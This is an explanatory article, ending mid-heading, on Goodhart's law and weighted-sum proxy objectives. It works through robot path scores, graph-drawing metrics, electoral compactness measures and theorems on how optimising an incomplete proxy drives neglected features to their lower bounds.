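# Goodhart's law and weighted-sum objectives: how hand-chosen geometric features diverge from the intended goal

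## Proxy objectives, weighted sums and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking the goal. The name comes from monetary policy, and most familiar examples involve people, such as teachers who drill pupils for the test or staff who chase a quota. The same problem occurs in design and engineering software, where nobody is cheating. A program searches for the best layout, route or movement and evaluates each candidate by a score that a designer has built from lengths, distances, angles and areas.

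The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, such as a readable diagram, a fast chip or a robot that hurts nobody, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The *proxy objective*, or proxy, is the computable score that the program optimises instead.

### Why designers use proxies

Often the reason is cost. Suppose a robot has to carry an open cup. A fluid-dynamics model could in principle predict whether the drink will slop over the rim, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated planning and control for obstacle-aware spill-free liquid transport*, point out that such models are often too expensive to run while a robot plans and moves. Cheaper models treat the liquid as a pendulum or a mass on a spring, and engineers typically have to tune those to the container and the liquid. Wang and colleagues constrain an angle instead. When a container accelerates sideways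 at a rate a_x and upwards at a rate a_z, a simplified model puts the surface of the liquid at an angle θ from the horizontal, where

(a_z + g) tan θ = a_x

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot leans the cup by the same angle in the direction of the acceleration, the drink stays still relative to the cup. The robot can work out how far the cup is from that ideal lean using only the cup's motion and orientation, without knowing whether it holds water or syrup.

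Wang and colleagues call this angle an "indirect measure" of how well the robot avoids sloshing. Its error is at most the angle between the predicted surface and the real one, an angle they assume is small but do not measure. They also warn that the model may be less accurate when the waves are large or the motion is close to the liquid's natural frequency. Within those limits, all 30 of their trials on a real robot, with six combinations of container and liquid, ended without a spill.

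Other goals can only be measured too late to guide a search (the speed of a chip is only certain once the layout is finished), and some, like readability, have no agreed formula. People also choose proxies because they are easy to measure. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) writes that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important." One of his examples is the h-index, a count of a scientist's well-cited papers. Its inventor recommended it as easy to compute, and Manheim thinks the availability of citation data largely dictated the choice. Geometric features are strongly tempting for the same reason, because design software already stores the position and shape of every object.

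### The weighted sum

One length or angle rarely covers a whole goal, so designers combine several. Each measured quantity that enters the score is a *feature*, and a feature is geometric if the program computes it from positions and shapes. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a feature before the program adds the features up. For an option x with k features, the proxy is the *weighted sum*

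P(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

where each f is a feature and each w its weight. Mathematicians also call this linear scalarisation, since it turns a list of numbers into a single one. V(x) stands for the intended goal: how good option x really is for the person who wanted the result. P is a formula that somebody chose. V may have no formula.

Robotics researchers use this form. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Four features matter for the task: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. The program computes these features at each point of the path, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results over the whole path. The robot does not know the person's true weights and has to infer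 them from demonstrations and answers to questions. The simulated user in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) similarly trades off the length of the robot's path against the height of the coffee above the table and its distance from a person. In one test, the user's true objective gives height a weight of 0.5 and distance from the person a weight of 0, so this user does not care how close the cup comes to the person.

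Both set-ups generously assume that the simulated person's goal is a weighted sum of features that the robot can compute, so V has the same form as P and only the weights are uncertain. A real person's goal may not be a weighted sum of such features.

### An illustration: a full cup on a desk

Take a robot arm that must carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The person at the desk wants the drink delivered without a spill and without damage. The designer cannot compute that, and so scores each path on three features: its length in metres, its clearance in centimetres, meaning the smallest distance between the cup and any object, and its tilt in degrees, meaning the largest angle between the cup and the vertical. Length and tilt count against a path and clearance counts for it:

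P = −10 × length + 1 × clearance − 2 × tilt

The arm has three paths to choose from.

| Path | Length | Clearance | Tilt | Score P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.8 m | 4 cm | 2° | −8 |
| Upright curve | 1.2 m | 15 cm | 2° | −1 |
| Leaning curve | 1.3 m | 12 cm | 5° | −11 |

The upright curve scores −12 for length (−10 × 1.2), +15 for clearance and −4 for tilt (−2 × 2), for a total of −1. The straight line scores −8 + 4 − 4 = −8, and the leaning curve scores −13 + 12 − 10 = −11. The arm takes the upright curve because it has the highest score.

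Suppose the arm rounds the bend of the upright curve with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. By the formula above, tan θ is 2/9.8, or about 0.2, so the surface of the coffee tips by about 11.5 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres across, the coffee rises about 0.8 centimetres up the wall, and it spills if the cup has only half a centimetre of free rim. On the leaning curve, the arm takes the bend at about 0.86 metres per second squared and leans the cup five degrees into the turn, the angle that keeps the coffee still. The straight line is slow and spills nothing, but it passes uncomfortably close to the screen. The person would therefore rank the leaning curve first, the straight line second and the upright curve last, which is the reverse of the arm's ranking.

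An option is *Pareto-efficient* when no available option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The straight line and the upright curve are both Pareto-efficient, since the first is shorter and the second keeps further from the laptop. The best path, the leaning curve, is not Pareto-efficient because it is longer than the upright curve, nearer to the laptop and more tilted. The upright curve will therefore outscore it whatever sizes the designer gives the three weights, as long as their signs stay the same.

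Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier planner, designed for cluttered spaces, for this kind of mistake. It constrains the path only by a maximum tilt angle, as if the liquid always had time to settle.

### Agreement at the top of the ranking

A score implies a *preference ordering*, a ranking of the options from best to worst, and so do a person's wishes. Only the ordering affects which option is chosen. If the designer doubles every weight, or adds 100 to every score, the arm moves exactly as before. P can therefore estimate V poorly in absolute terms and still lead to the same choices as V, if it puts the options in the same order.

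Agreement between the proxy and the intended goal matters most near the top of the ranking, because the program carries out only the option that it ranks first. The designer's loss from relying on the proxy is the difference between V for the best available option and V for the option that the program chose. A measure of agreement over the whole list can be badly misleading about this loss. One such measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose there are ten options. A proxy that swaps the best two and ranks the other eight correctly has a correlation of 0.99 with the intended goal, but it picks the wrong option, and the loss can be large if only the best option avoids spilling coffee on the desk. A proxy that puts the best option first and the other nine in reverse order has a correlation of −0.45,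 but the loss is zero because it picks the best option.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recounts how the law began. In the early 1970s, central banks started to target the money supply, which they hoped they could manage, in order to control inflation, their actual goal. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances explained some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

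Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published the papers in 1976, lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Some of the collapse may occur even without pressure. If someone picks the steadiest of several noisy relationships, it will usually be less steady afterwards, because it looked steadiest partly by luck.

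The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, in versions that go back to 1969. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test.

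The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later. Manheim credits the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin with "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Only Campbell's law is explicitly about people who respond to a target. Goodhart's sentence is about statistical regularities and does not explain why they collapse, although he later added that people usually have an incentive to change their behaviour when a regulator tries to control it. Strathern's sentence mentions neither people nor statistics, though she was writing about an institution where people were being audited.

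Campbell's mechanism hardly applies to geometric scores, because objects such as a laptop and a cup do not move in response to a score that rewards clearance. Goodhart's sentence still applies, because a search program puts pressure on a regularity by discarding every low-scoring option. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, cover both situations by defining the effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen, only one of which requires a second party with its own aims.

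Strathern's wording is also too broad if read literally. A thermostat measures and targets room temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, uses this example to argue that the law is about proxies for things nobody can observe directly, and that a target should be the thing one cares about wherever possible. For the cup, that would mean scoring spills, but the designer uses tilt because the planner cannot count spills before they happen.

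### Where error can enter

Manheim and Garrabrant analyze a single metric and mention only in passing that several metrics behave similarly. A weighted sum has more parts, and P can diverge from V at five points.

1. A single measure can miss what the designer took it to stand for. The tilt feature compares the cup with the vertical, when the risk of a spill depends on the angle between the cup and the surface of the coffee. Put that second angle into the formula, with the same weights, and the leaning curve scores −1, the straight line about −8 and the upright curve about −20, which is the person's own order.

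2. The set of features can be wrong even if each feature is sound. The desk score has no term for the distance to the person, so a path that swings hot coffee past someone's face loses nothing by it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes tests of this situation, in which a robot arm has to learn a task while the feature for the laptop, the table or the cup is missing.

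3. The weights can set the wrong rates of exchange. In the desk score one degree of tilt costs as much as 20 centimetres of extra path, a rate that the person never agreed to. Asking people does not settle the matter easily either: Merker and colleagues start from the finding that someone who teaches a robot attends to some features and neglects others, which leaves the robot with misleading weights for the neglected ones.

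4. Adding the features up lets a surplus on one pay for a shortfall on another. A path that knocks the laptop has a clearance of zero, and it can still win if it is short enough and level enough. The person may not regard a broken laptop as something that a shorter path can make up for.

5. Selection by the optimiser can turn a rare error into the usual result. With three paths on offer, the arm may never meet one whose score is high for the wrong reason. Merker and colleagues built a bank of 50,000 paths for each of their simulated scenes, and a program that takes the highest score out of 50,000 is far more likely to land on such a path, even if very few of them are in the bank.

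## What a geometric measure keeps and what it discards

The robot arm in the coffee example went wrong because its tilt feature didn't measure the surface of the coffee. Every geometric feature leaves something out because it reduces a whole shape to one number, and very different shapes can produce the same number.

A diagram of 100 points has 200 coordinates. Fixing the value of one feature usually leaves 199 degrees of freedom, and fixing four leaves 196. This freedom is a problem only when diagrams with the same score differ much in quality. Researchers have found such cases in network diagrams and electoral districts, two fields where geometric scores are common.

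### Different drawings with the same scores

A mathematical graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, such as people and their friendships. To draw it, a program places each node at a point on the page and draws each edge as a straight line. The intended goal is a drawing that people can read. In *Same Quality Metrics, Different Graph Drawings*, van Wageningen and Mchedlidze (2025) tested four features that researchers use to judge drawings.

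- *Stress* compares distances on the page with distances in the graph. The graph distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on a path between them. For each pair of nodes, the program rescales the drawing, subtracts the graph distance from the distance on the page, divides by the graph distance and squares the result. Stress is the average over all pairs.
- *Edge-length deviation* is the standard deviation of the edge lengths.
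- *Crossing number* is the number of pairs of edges that cross.
- *Angular resolution* concerns the angles between edges that meet at a node. A node with four edges has at best 90 degrees between neighbouring edges. If its smallest angle is 45 degrees, it falls short by half. The metric is the average shortfall over all nodes with at least two edges.

Lower values are better on all four. Only stress depends directly on how well the drawing reflects the structure of the graph.

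Van Wageningen and Mchedlidze began with a good drawing from a standard layout program and chose a target shape: an X, a circle, a grid, vertical lines, horizontal lines or a dinosaur. Their own program then repeated the same steps 30,000 times.

1. It shifts a few randomly chosen nodes, at most a fifteenth of them, by a small random amount.
2. It checks whether the nodes are now closer to the target shape. If they are not, it normally tries another shift. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a shift in the wrong direction, with a probability that falls from 0.4 at the start to 0.001 at the end.
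3. It recalculates whichever metrics the researchers want to hold constant, and keeps the shift only if each of them is still within a set tolerance of its value in the original drawing.

The tolerance was 0.0025 in either direction for stress, edge-length deviation and angular resolution, and 5% for the number of crossings. The program compared each new drawing with the original rather than the previous one, so small errors could not add up over thousands of steps.

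The researchers tried this on five graphs with between 105 and 307 nodes. While holding any one of edge-length deviation, crossings or angular resolution constant, the program could turn a tree-like graph with 142 nodes and only 175 edges into a nearly perfect version of every target, including the dinosaur. Someone who knew only that value could not have told the careful layout from the dinosaur. The researchers also made a video of a dancing person from 24 drawings with almost the same edge-length deviation.

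Stress was the hardest single metric to fool, as expected. Crossings were easier to fool than expected, even though a small shift often creates or removes several. The results also depended on the graph. Most attempts failed on a mesh-like graph with 307 nodes and 1,108 edges, which never came close to the dinosaur.

Holding several metrics at once made the task much harder. The program sometimes succeeded with two, though stress and crossings were a fairly hard pair. Holding three was hard, and with all four the program almost never reached the target, except with the tree-like graph. Extra features therefore make a measure harder to game, especially if they rule out different kinds of bad drawing. Van Wageningen and Mchedlidze recommend combining metrics of structure, such as stress, with metrics of readability, such as crossings.

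The failed searches are weaker evidence than the successful ones. A dinosaur with the right scores proves that such a drawing exists, but a failed search may only mean that random shifts are a poor way to find one. The researchers suggest that better search methods could go further. They did not ask anyone to read the morphed drawings, so how misleading these are is untested. The experiment also doesn't show how often an ordinary layout program would produce a drawing like this. The morphing program steered towards an absurd shape, which helps expose a score's weaknesses but is not what layout programs do.

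### A combined score that predicted performance

Some evidence also supports such features. In *An Aggregation-Based Overall Quality Measurement for Visualization*, Huang (2013) combined four of them into a single score and tested it on people. The features were the number of crossings, the smallest angle at which two edges cross, the smallest angle between neighbouring edges at a node, and the standard deviation of edge lengths.

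These have different units, so Huang first converted each into a z-score: the drawing's value minus the average over all the drawings under comparison, divided by the standard deviation. If three drawings have 2, 7 and 6 crossings, the average is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.65 and the z-scores are about −1.1, 0.8 and 0.4. The overall score is

O = −z(crossings) + z(crossing angle) + z(angle at nodes) − z(edge-length deviation)

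This is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1 or −1.

In Huang's experiment, 35 students each looked at 30 drawings of the same graph, with 39 nodes and 48 edges, and had to find the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. Huang recorded their time and accuracy, asked them to rate their mental effort from 1 to 9, and calculated an overall efficiency measure. Students did better on drawings with higher scores. The score's correlation was −0.54 with time, −0.69 with effort, 0.58 with accuracy and 0.72 with efficiency.

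These correlations are strong for four simple features with equal weights, but they leave much of the variation between drawings unexplained. A correlation of 0.72 means that the score accounts for about half of the variation in efficiency, and it accounts for less than a third of the variation in time. Huang also points out that the study used only one task and that the linear formula is an oversimplification, since an earlier experiment found a curved relationship between crossing angles and response time.

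Huang's results are compatible with the dinosaurs. All 30 of Huang's drawings came from the same kind of layout algorithm, run with different settings and starting positions. Among drawings like these, the ones with few crossings and even edges are probably also decent in ways the score doesn't measure. The morphing program removed that correlation by changing everything except the metrics it held constant.

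In *Aesthetic Discrimination of Graph Layouts*, Klammler, Mchedlidze and Pak (2018) ran a larger comparison on about 36,000 pairs of drawings. Nobody had judged the pairs, and the researchers assumed that a standard layout was better than one they had scrambled or distorted. Huang's four features, with weights fitted to the data, picked the presumed better drawing in 92.8% of pairs. Stress alone did so in 93.5%, and a neural network with a wider set of features in 96.5%. The high percentages therefore mainly show that geometric features can detect scrambling.

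Telling two good drawings apart is harder, as Pupyrev (2026) found in *How to Draw a Planar Graph*, a study of graphs that can be drawn without crossings. One program produces drawings by several methods, ranks them by the average of ten geometric features, and nudges the nodes of the best ones to raise that average. Over 646 graphs it scored 0.78, compared with 0.66 for reference drawings made mostly by people. Pupyrev does not conclude that the program draws better than people. In one example its drawing has uneven spacing and several narrow regions, and in another it hides a long ladder-like structure that is easy to see in the human version. These are Pupyrev's own observations, since the study had no human judges, and the paper lists finding a geometric measure that agrees with human judgement as an open problem.

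### One number for the shape of a district

Electoral districts raise the same problem with higher stakes. Most American legislatures are elected by district, and whoever draws the boundaries can favour a party, a practice known as gerrymandering. Duchin and Tenner (2018) explain in *Discrete Geometry for Electoral Geography* that a mapmaker can pack the other side's voters into a few districts and spread the rest thinly over the others. This can produce long, twisted districts, so 37 of the 50 states have some kind of compactness requirement, although the law rarely defines the word.

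The score that experts cite most often in court is the Polsby-Popper score, named after two law scholars who proposed it in 1991. For a district with area A and perimeter P, it is

4πA / P²

A circle of radius r has area πr² and perimeter 2πr, so its score is 4π²r² / 4π²r² = 1. No other shape reaches 1, because a circle encloses the most area for a given perimeter. A square with sides of length 1 has a perimeter of 4 and scores 4π/16, or 0.785. A 4-by-1 rectangle has an area of 4 and a perimeter of 10 and scores 16π/100, or 0.503. Size doesn't affect the score, since doubling every length multiplies both A and P² by four.

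Replacing the square's straight sides with fine teeth can lengthen the perimeter from 4 to 5 while keeping the area at 1. The score is then 4π/25, or about 0.503, the same as the rectangle's, even though the toothed shape looks like a square from a distance.

Two other common scores compare the district with a simpler shape around it. The Reock score divides the district's area by the area of the smallest circle that contains it. The convex hull score divides the district's area by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it.

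| Shape | Polsby-Popper | Reock | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 0.785 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4-by-1 rectangle | 0.503 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Square with fine teeth | 0.503 | about 0.6 | about 1 |

Each score discards something different. The Reock score separates the rectangle from the toothed square, but the teeth barely change it. The convex hull score is practically equal for all four shapes. In *Compactness, by the numbers*, Duchin also gives an example of an unreasonable district with an excellent Reock score.

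Compactness measures give similarly conflicting results for real districts. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021), in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, applied seven measures to four Alabama state house districts and got seven different rankings. A mapmaker who is allowed to choose the measure can therefore often pick one that gives the ranking they want.

### Two measurements of the same district

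Even after people agree on a formula, someone has to choose the data to use in it. Duchin and Tenner give the example of Alabama's 1st congressional district, which borders the Gulf of Mexico. In one US Census Bureau file, the district has a Polsby-Popper score of 0.162 and ranks 318th out of 435, but in another it scores 0.111 and ranks 367th. The files differ in how they treat the water and how much boundary detail they include.

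A finer map follows more of the small bends in a coast or river, which can lengthen a district's perimeter a great deal while hardly changing its area, so the score falls. Barnes and Solomon (2018), in *Gerrymandering and Compactness*, found that a congressional district's boundary has on average 8,914 points in the most detailed version of the Census Bureau's data and 70 in the coarsest. They also discuss islands, holes, state borders that a district has to follow, and the projection that turns the Earth's curved surface into a flat map. An analyst can add up the areas and perimeters of a district in several pieces in more than one way, and 84 of the 441 districts in one of their datasets had several pieces.

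To see how far these choices could be abused, Barnes and Solomon took ten districts reputed to be gerrymandered and used a program to find the settings that made each look worst and best relative to other districts. The program could make three of them, in North Carolina, Illinois and Pennsylvania, look like either obvious outliers or typical districts. Others, such as North Carolina's 12th, moved closer to the average but remained unusual. These results overstate the effect of technical details, because the program could also switch between compactness scores. Texas's 33rd district, for instance, looked worst under a convex hull score and best under a Reock score. But an expert witness might have the same freedom if the law only uses the word "compact".

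The choice of projection has attracted its own theorem. Bar-Natan, Najt and Schutzman (2019), in *The Gerrymandering Jumble*, proved that no flat map can preserve the order of all regions under the Polsby-Popper, Reock or convex hull score. For Polsby-Popper the argument is short:

1. On a flat map, every circle scores 1, whatever its size. On a sphere, a larger round cap scores higher than a smaller one.
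2. Take a round cap B on the globe and look at its image on the map. Draw a circle strictly inside that image.
3. Carry the circle back to the globe, where it becomes a region A inside B. Since A is smaller than B, and no region of a given area on the sphere beats a round cap, A scores lower than B.
4. On the map, however, A is a circle and has the highest possible score, so B cannot beat it there.

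The theorem guarantees that some pair of regions changes order, but those regions need not be real districts. Bar-Natan and colleagues therefore also compared scores for actual congressional districts, using the default projection in the Census Bureau's data, which spaces lines of latitude and longitude evenly. The Polsby-Popper and convex hull rankings changed little, but the Reock rankings had almost no correlation with the true ones.

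An analyst can largely avoid this by using a suitable projection. Barnes and Solomon found that switching from a projection fitted to each district to one fitted to the mainland United States changed scores by less than 0.009 in 99% of cases. The level of detail and the treatment of coastlines are harder to settle than the projection because no single choice is clearly correct.

### Fitting the features to human judgement

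The people who designed the features discussed so far decided in advance what compactness should mean. Kaufman and colleagues instead suspected that people largely agree on which districts are compact, even though no formula captures this shared judgement, so they set out to measure it and then predict it.

Their first attempt to measure it failed. They showed 40 people 20 pairs of districts and asked which of each pair was more compact. On average, two people agreed on 54% of the pairs, when coin flips would have given 50%. Two weeks later, the same people agreed with their earlier answers only 65% of the time. The researchers then asked people to rank 100 districts at once. Agreement on the same pairs rose to 75% between people and 88% within one person over time. One explanation they offer is that people comparing isolated pairs may judge one by roundness and the next by length, whereas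 a full ranking encourages a single standard.

They collected rankings for six sets of 100 districts and calculated geometric features for each district, including the seven measures that had given conflicting results for Alabama. They used a combination of statistical models to predict the rankings from these features alone. To test it, they trained it on five sets and predicted the rankings in the sixth, repeating this until they had tested it on every set. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was between 0.92 and 0.96.

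They then recruited 96 judges and public officials with some responsibility for redistricting, along with 102 others, including students, lawyers, consultants and paid online workers. Everyone ranked the same 20 districts, none of which the model had seen. The model's predictions again closely matched the rankings, with no significant differences between the groups.

This is good evidence that geometric features can contain enough information to reproduce a human judgement. But the accuracy came from fitting a model that is not a weighted sum of a few features. It includes decision trees and other methods that can treat a feature differently depending on the rest of the shape. The researchers looked for a simpler formula that worked nearly as well and did not find one, though they leave open whether one exists.

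No single measure was a safe substitute for the model. Across 778 sets of legislative districts, the convex hull score matched the model most closely more often than any other existing measure, but only in 54.5% of cases. The Polsby-Popper score had a correlation of 0.95 with the model for Indiana's 1970 districts and −0.37 for its 1890 districts. A designer who had validated the score on the 1970 districts would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been badly wrong to rely on it for those of 1890.

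The model achieved its high accuracy on real districts, which nobody had drawn to exploit its errors. A mapmaker who searched thousands of possible districts for a high predicted rank might find shapes that people would rank much lower, just as van Wageningen and Mchedlidze found strange drawings with good metric scores.

### Compact districts and fair maps

Even a model that always matched people's judgments of compactness would measure only how a district looks. Fairness between parties depends on where their voters live, and none of the three standard scores uses that information, so two states with identical district boundaries but completely different voters would get identical scores.

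In *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, Alexeev and Mixon (2017) show that districts with straight boundaries can still heavily favor either party. They divided Wisconsin into eight hypothetical districts using only straight lines, each of which split a region into two parts with nearly equal populations. They used the 2016 presidential election to approximate where each party's supporters live. Donald Trump received 1,405,284 votes in the state and Hillary Clinton 1,382,536. From the same votes, lines chosen to help the Republicans gave them all eight districts, while lines chosen to help the Democrats gave them seven, the most that a party with fewer votes overall could win.

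Alexeev and Mixon also prove a general result for a simplified case. A circular state has two districts, and each voter supports either party with equal probability. One party draws the boundary, but must split the state into two half-discs with equal numbers of voters. They show that half-discs are the most compact districts possible by three measures: perimeter, convexity and how spread out the land is.

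The mapmaker still has an advantage because it can choose the angle of the cut. If the line is turned through 180 degrees, the two sides swap places, so if the party had more supporters on the left at the start, it has more on the right at the end. At some angle in between, its supporters must be split almost evenly. If the party has a majority in the whole state, it wins both districts at that angle. When the two parties are equally popular and the number of voters is very large, this happens half of the time. The party loses both districts about 4% of the time and otherwise wins one, so on average it wins about 73% of the districts.

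The model is far simpler than any real state, and the Wisconsin maps were based only on population and votes. Neither shows that compactness rules are useless, since such rules may still limit a mapmaker's options. But the mapmaker has a stake in the outcome, as in the cases Campbell's law describes, and can look for a map that satisfies the rule and also wins seats.

Judges, officials and students might well agree that the districts in both Wisconsin maps are compact, but that would not mean they agree that either map is fair. Kaufman and colleagues did not ask them about fairness, and withheld any information about which party a district would help so that political preferences would not bias the rankings. They also note that researchers still dispute whether compactness rules restrain gerrymandering at all.

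## Choosing the wrong set of features

Designers can leave out something that matters, count one thing twice, or reward a means as if it were an end. A compactness score, for example, leaves out a district's voters, no matter how precisely it measures the district's shape.

### The unlisted laptop

Suppose the robot arm from the coffee example calculates clearance from a list of objects on the desk. The list includes a lamp and a monitor but not the laptop, which lies directly under the shortest path. The weights are still −10 for length, 1 for clearance and −2 for tilt.

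| Path | Length | Clearance from listed objects | Tilt | Score P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.8 m | 15 cm | 2° | 3 |
| Around the laptop | 1.2 m | 15 cm | 2° | −1 |

The arm carries the coffee over the keyboard. Different weights would not prevent this, because length is the only feature that differs between this path and the longer one around the keyboard, and any penalty on length favours the shorter path.

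The person would accept 0.4 metres of extra path to keep the coffee away from the laptop, but the detour only lowers the score. An omitted feature often ends up worse than it would by chance, because protecting it tends to use up something the score does count. The optimiser can then raise the score by giving up the protection.

### Why neglected features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this in a model with five parts.

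1. A state of the world is a list of features. The list covers everything the person cares about, including things nobody can measure, and the person always wants more of each. True utility, the model's version of the intended goal, therefore rises with every feature.
2. The features share a limited resource. A cost function rises whenever any feature rises, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit.
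3. Each feature has a lower bound.
4. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises with each of those.
5. A robot starts from the present state and moves through feasible states. In the long run it brings the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose one missing feature were still above its lower bound. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the original state did not maximize it.

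A neglected feature has zero weight in the proxy, so the robot will give up any amount of it for a tiny gain in a feature the proxy includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero. The system then ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement, and no diversity or well-being. The proxy is 14.1, up from 10 in the best state, while true utility has fallen from 20 to 14.1.

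The theorem does not prove that neglecting a feature always does harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example where it does none. Two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. The optimiser puts everything into y and leaves x at zero, which is also the best state for the person. Distinguishing cases like this from harmful ones requires a further condition.

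Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It concerns the set of all states that reach a given level of true utility within the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Compactness holds if, for every level, this set is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, any large enough change to the world either exceeds the resource limit or brings true utility below the chosen level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this, since the more there is of a feature, the less utility another unit of the resource adds.

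Their second theorem shows that under Compactness, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, if a neglected feature can fall far enough. Without Compactness, there is always some incomplete proxy that avoids this.

### When neglect makes things worse

The proviso about how far a feature can fall matters a great deal, as another of Neth's examples shows. Again there are two features, perhaps happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the shared constraint is

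2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the amount of the resource it uses. The best state divides the resource equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. Both features are about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Then y ends at 0 by the first theorem. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and true utility both end at about 4.25. Whether that is an improvement depends on the starting point. The table assumes that the optimiser lowers y only when the constraint requires it.

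| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| True utility just before y has to fall | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 6, at (4, 2) |
| True utility at the end, (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

From both starting points, true utility first rises and then falls. The last stretch is a very bad trade, because y falls by two units while x rises only from 4 to 4.25. Even so, someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, while someone who starts at (3, 3) ends up much worse off.

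Compactness holds in both cases because it depends only on true utility and the cost function, which are the same. Neth therefore argues that the condition is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy makes things worse. In this example, the lower bound on y limits the damage. If y could fall to −10, x would gain less than 0.08 more and true utility would drop to about −5.7. The second theorem applies when the bounds are low enough, and the real ones may not be.

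Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever true utility has a lower bound. Every feasible state then meets that bound, including states where a feature is indefinitely low, so the set of feasible states that meet it is unbounded. Neth gives an example that squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The ranking of states does not change, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and maximising x still leads to (4.25, 0), but Compactness now fails. Since a choice between states depends only on their ranking, a condition that can change while the ranking stays the same is a poor test of whether the proxy leads to a bad choice.

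Neth offers two replacements.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one neglected feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: in the starting state, some neglected feature is above its lower bound, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

Minimal Balance and the first theorem together imply that the proxy's best state is not the person's best state. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either start, and the loss compared with the best state is about 2.4. Minimal Balance doesn't imply that the person would have been better off without the optimiser, but Actual Balance does. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where every state with y at 0 is worse than the 6 the person already had, and the person loses 1.75 compared with the start. It fails from (2, 2), where the person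 gains 0.25.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. It is the assumption that the neglected feature's minimum would be worse than the present, and the theorem shows only that the feature reaches that minimum. This makes it less impressive as mathematics but quite useful in practice, because a designer can check it one feature at a time. For example, the designer can ask whether the person would rather have fetched the coffee without the robot if the cup passed directly over the laptop.

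All of these results concern the long run. They don't show how soon true utility starts to fall, or whether a particular optimiser will reach that point. The main model also leaves out uncertainty, though Neth sketches a version in which each feature is an expected value. The results also require the features to conflict. If the laptop lay at the far end of the desk, the shortest path would miss it anyway, and leaving it out of the objective would do no harm.

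### Holding the rest of the world still

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot to change any feature the proxy leaves out. If the proxy then scores the remaining features as the person would, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to change the proxy during optimization. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small amount of the resource produces four times as much y as x, because 2^4 is four times 2^2. A designer who noticed this could switch the proxy from x to y, and keep switching to whichever feature would increase more with the same amount of the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind improve true utility, as long as the robot never lowers a neglected feature without using the resources this frees. If the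 designer can also hold other features fixed, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires measurements of every feature and of its effect on true utility. A designer who had those measurements would have little need for a proxy. Stopping when things get worse requires only knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell.

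### Agents paid on incomplete measures

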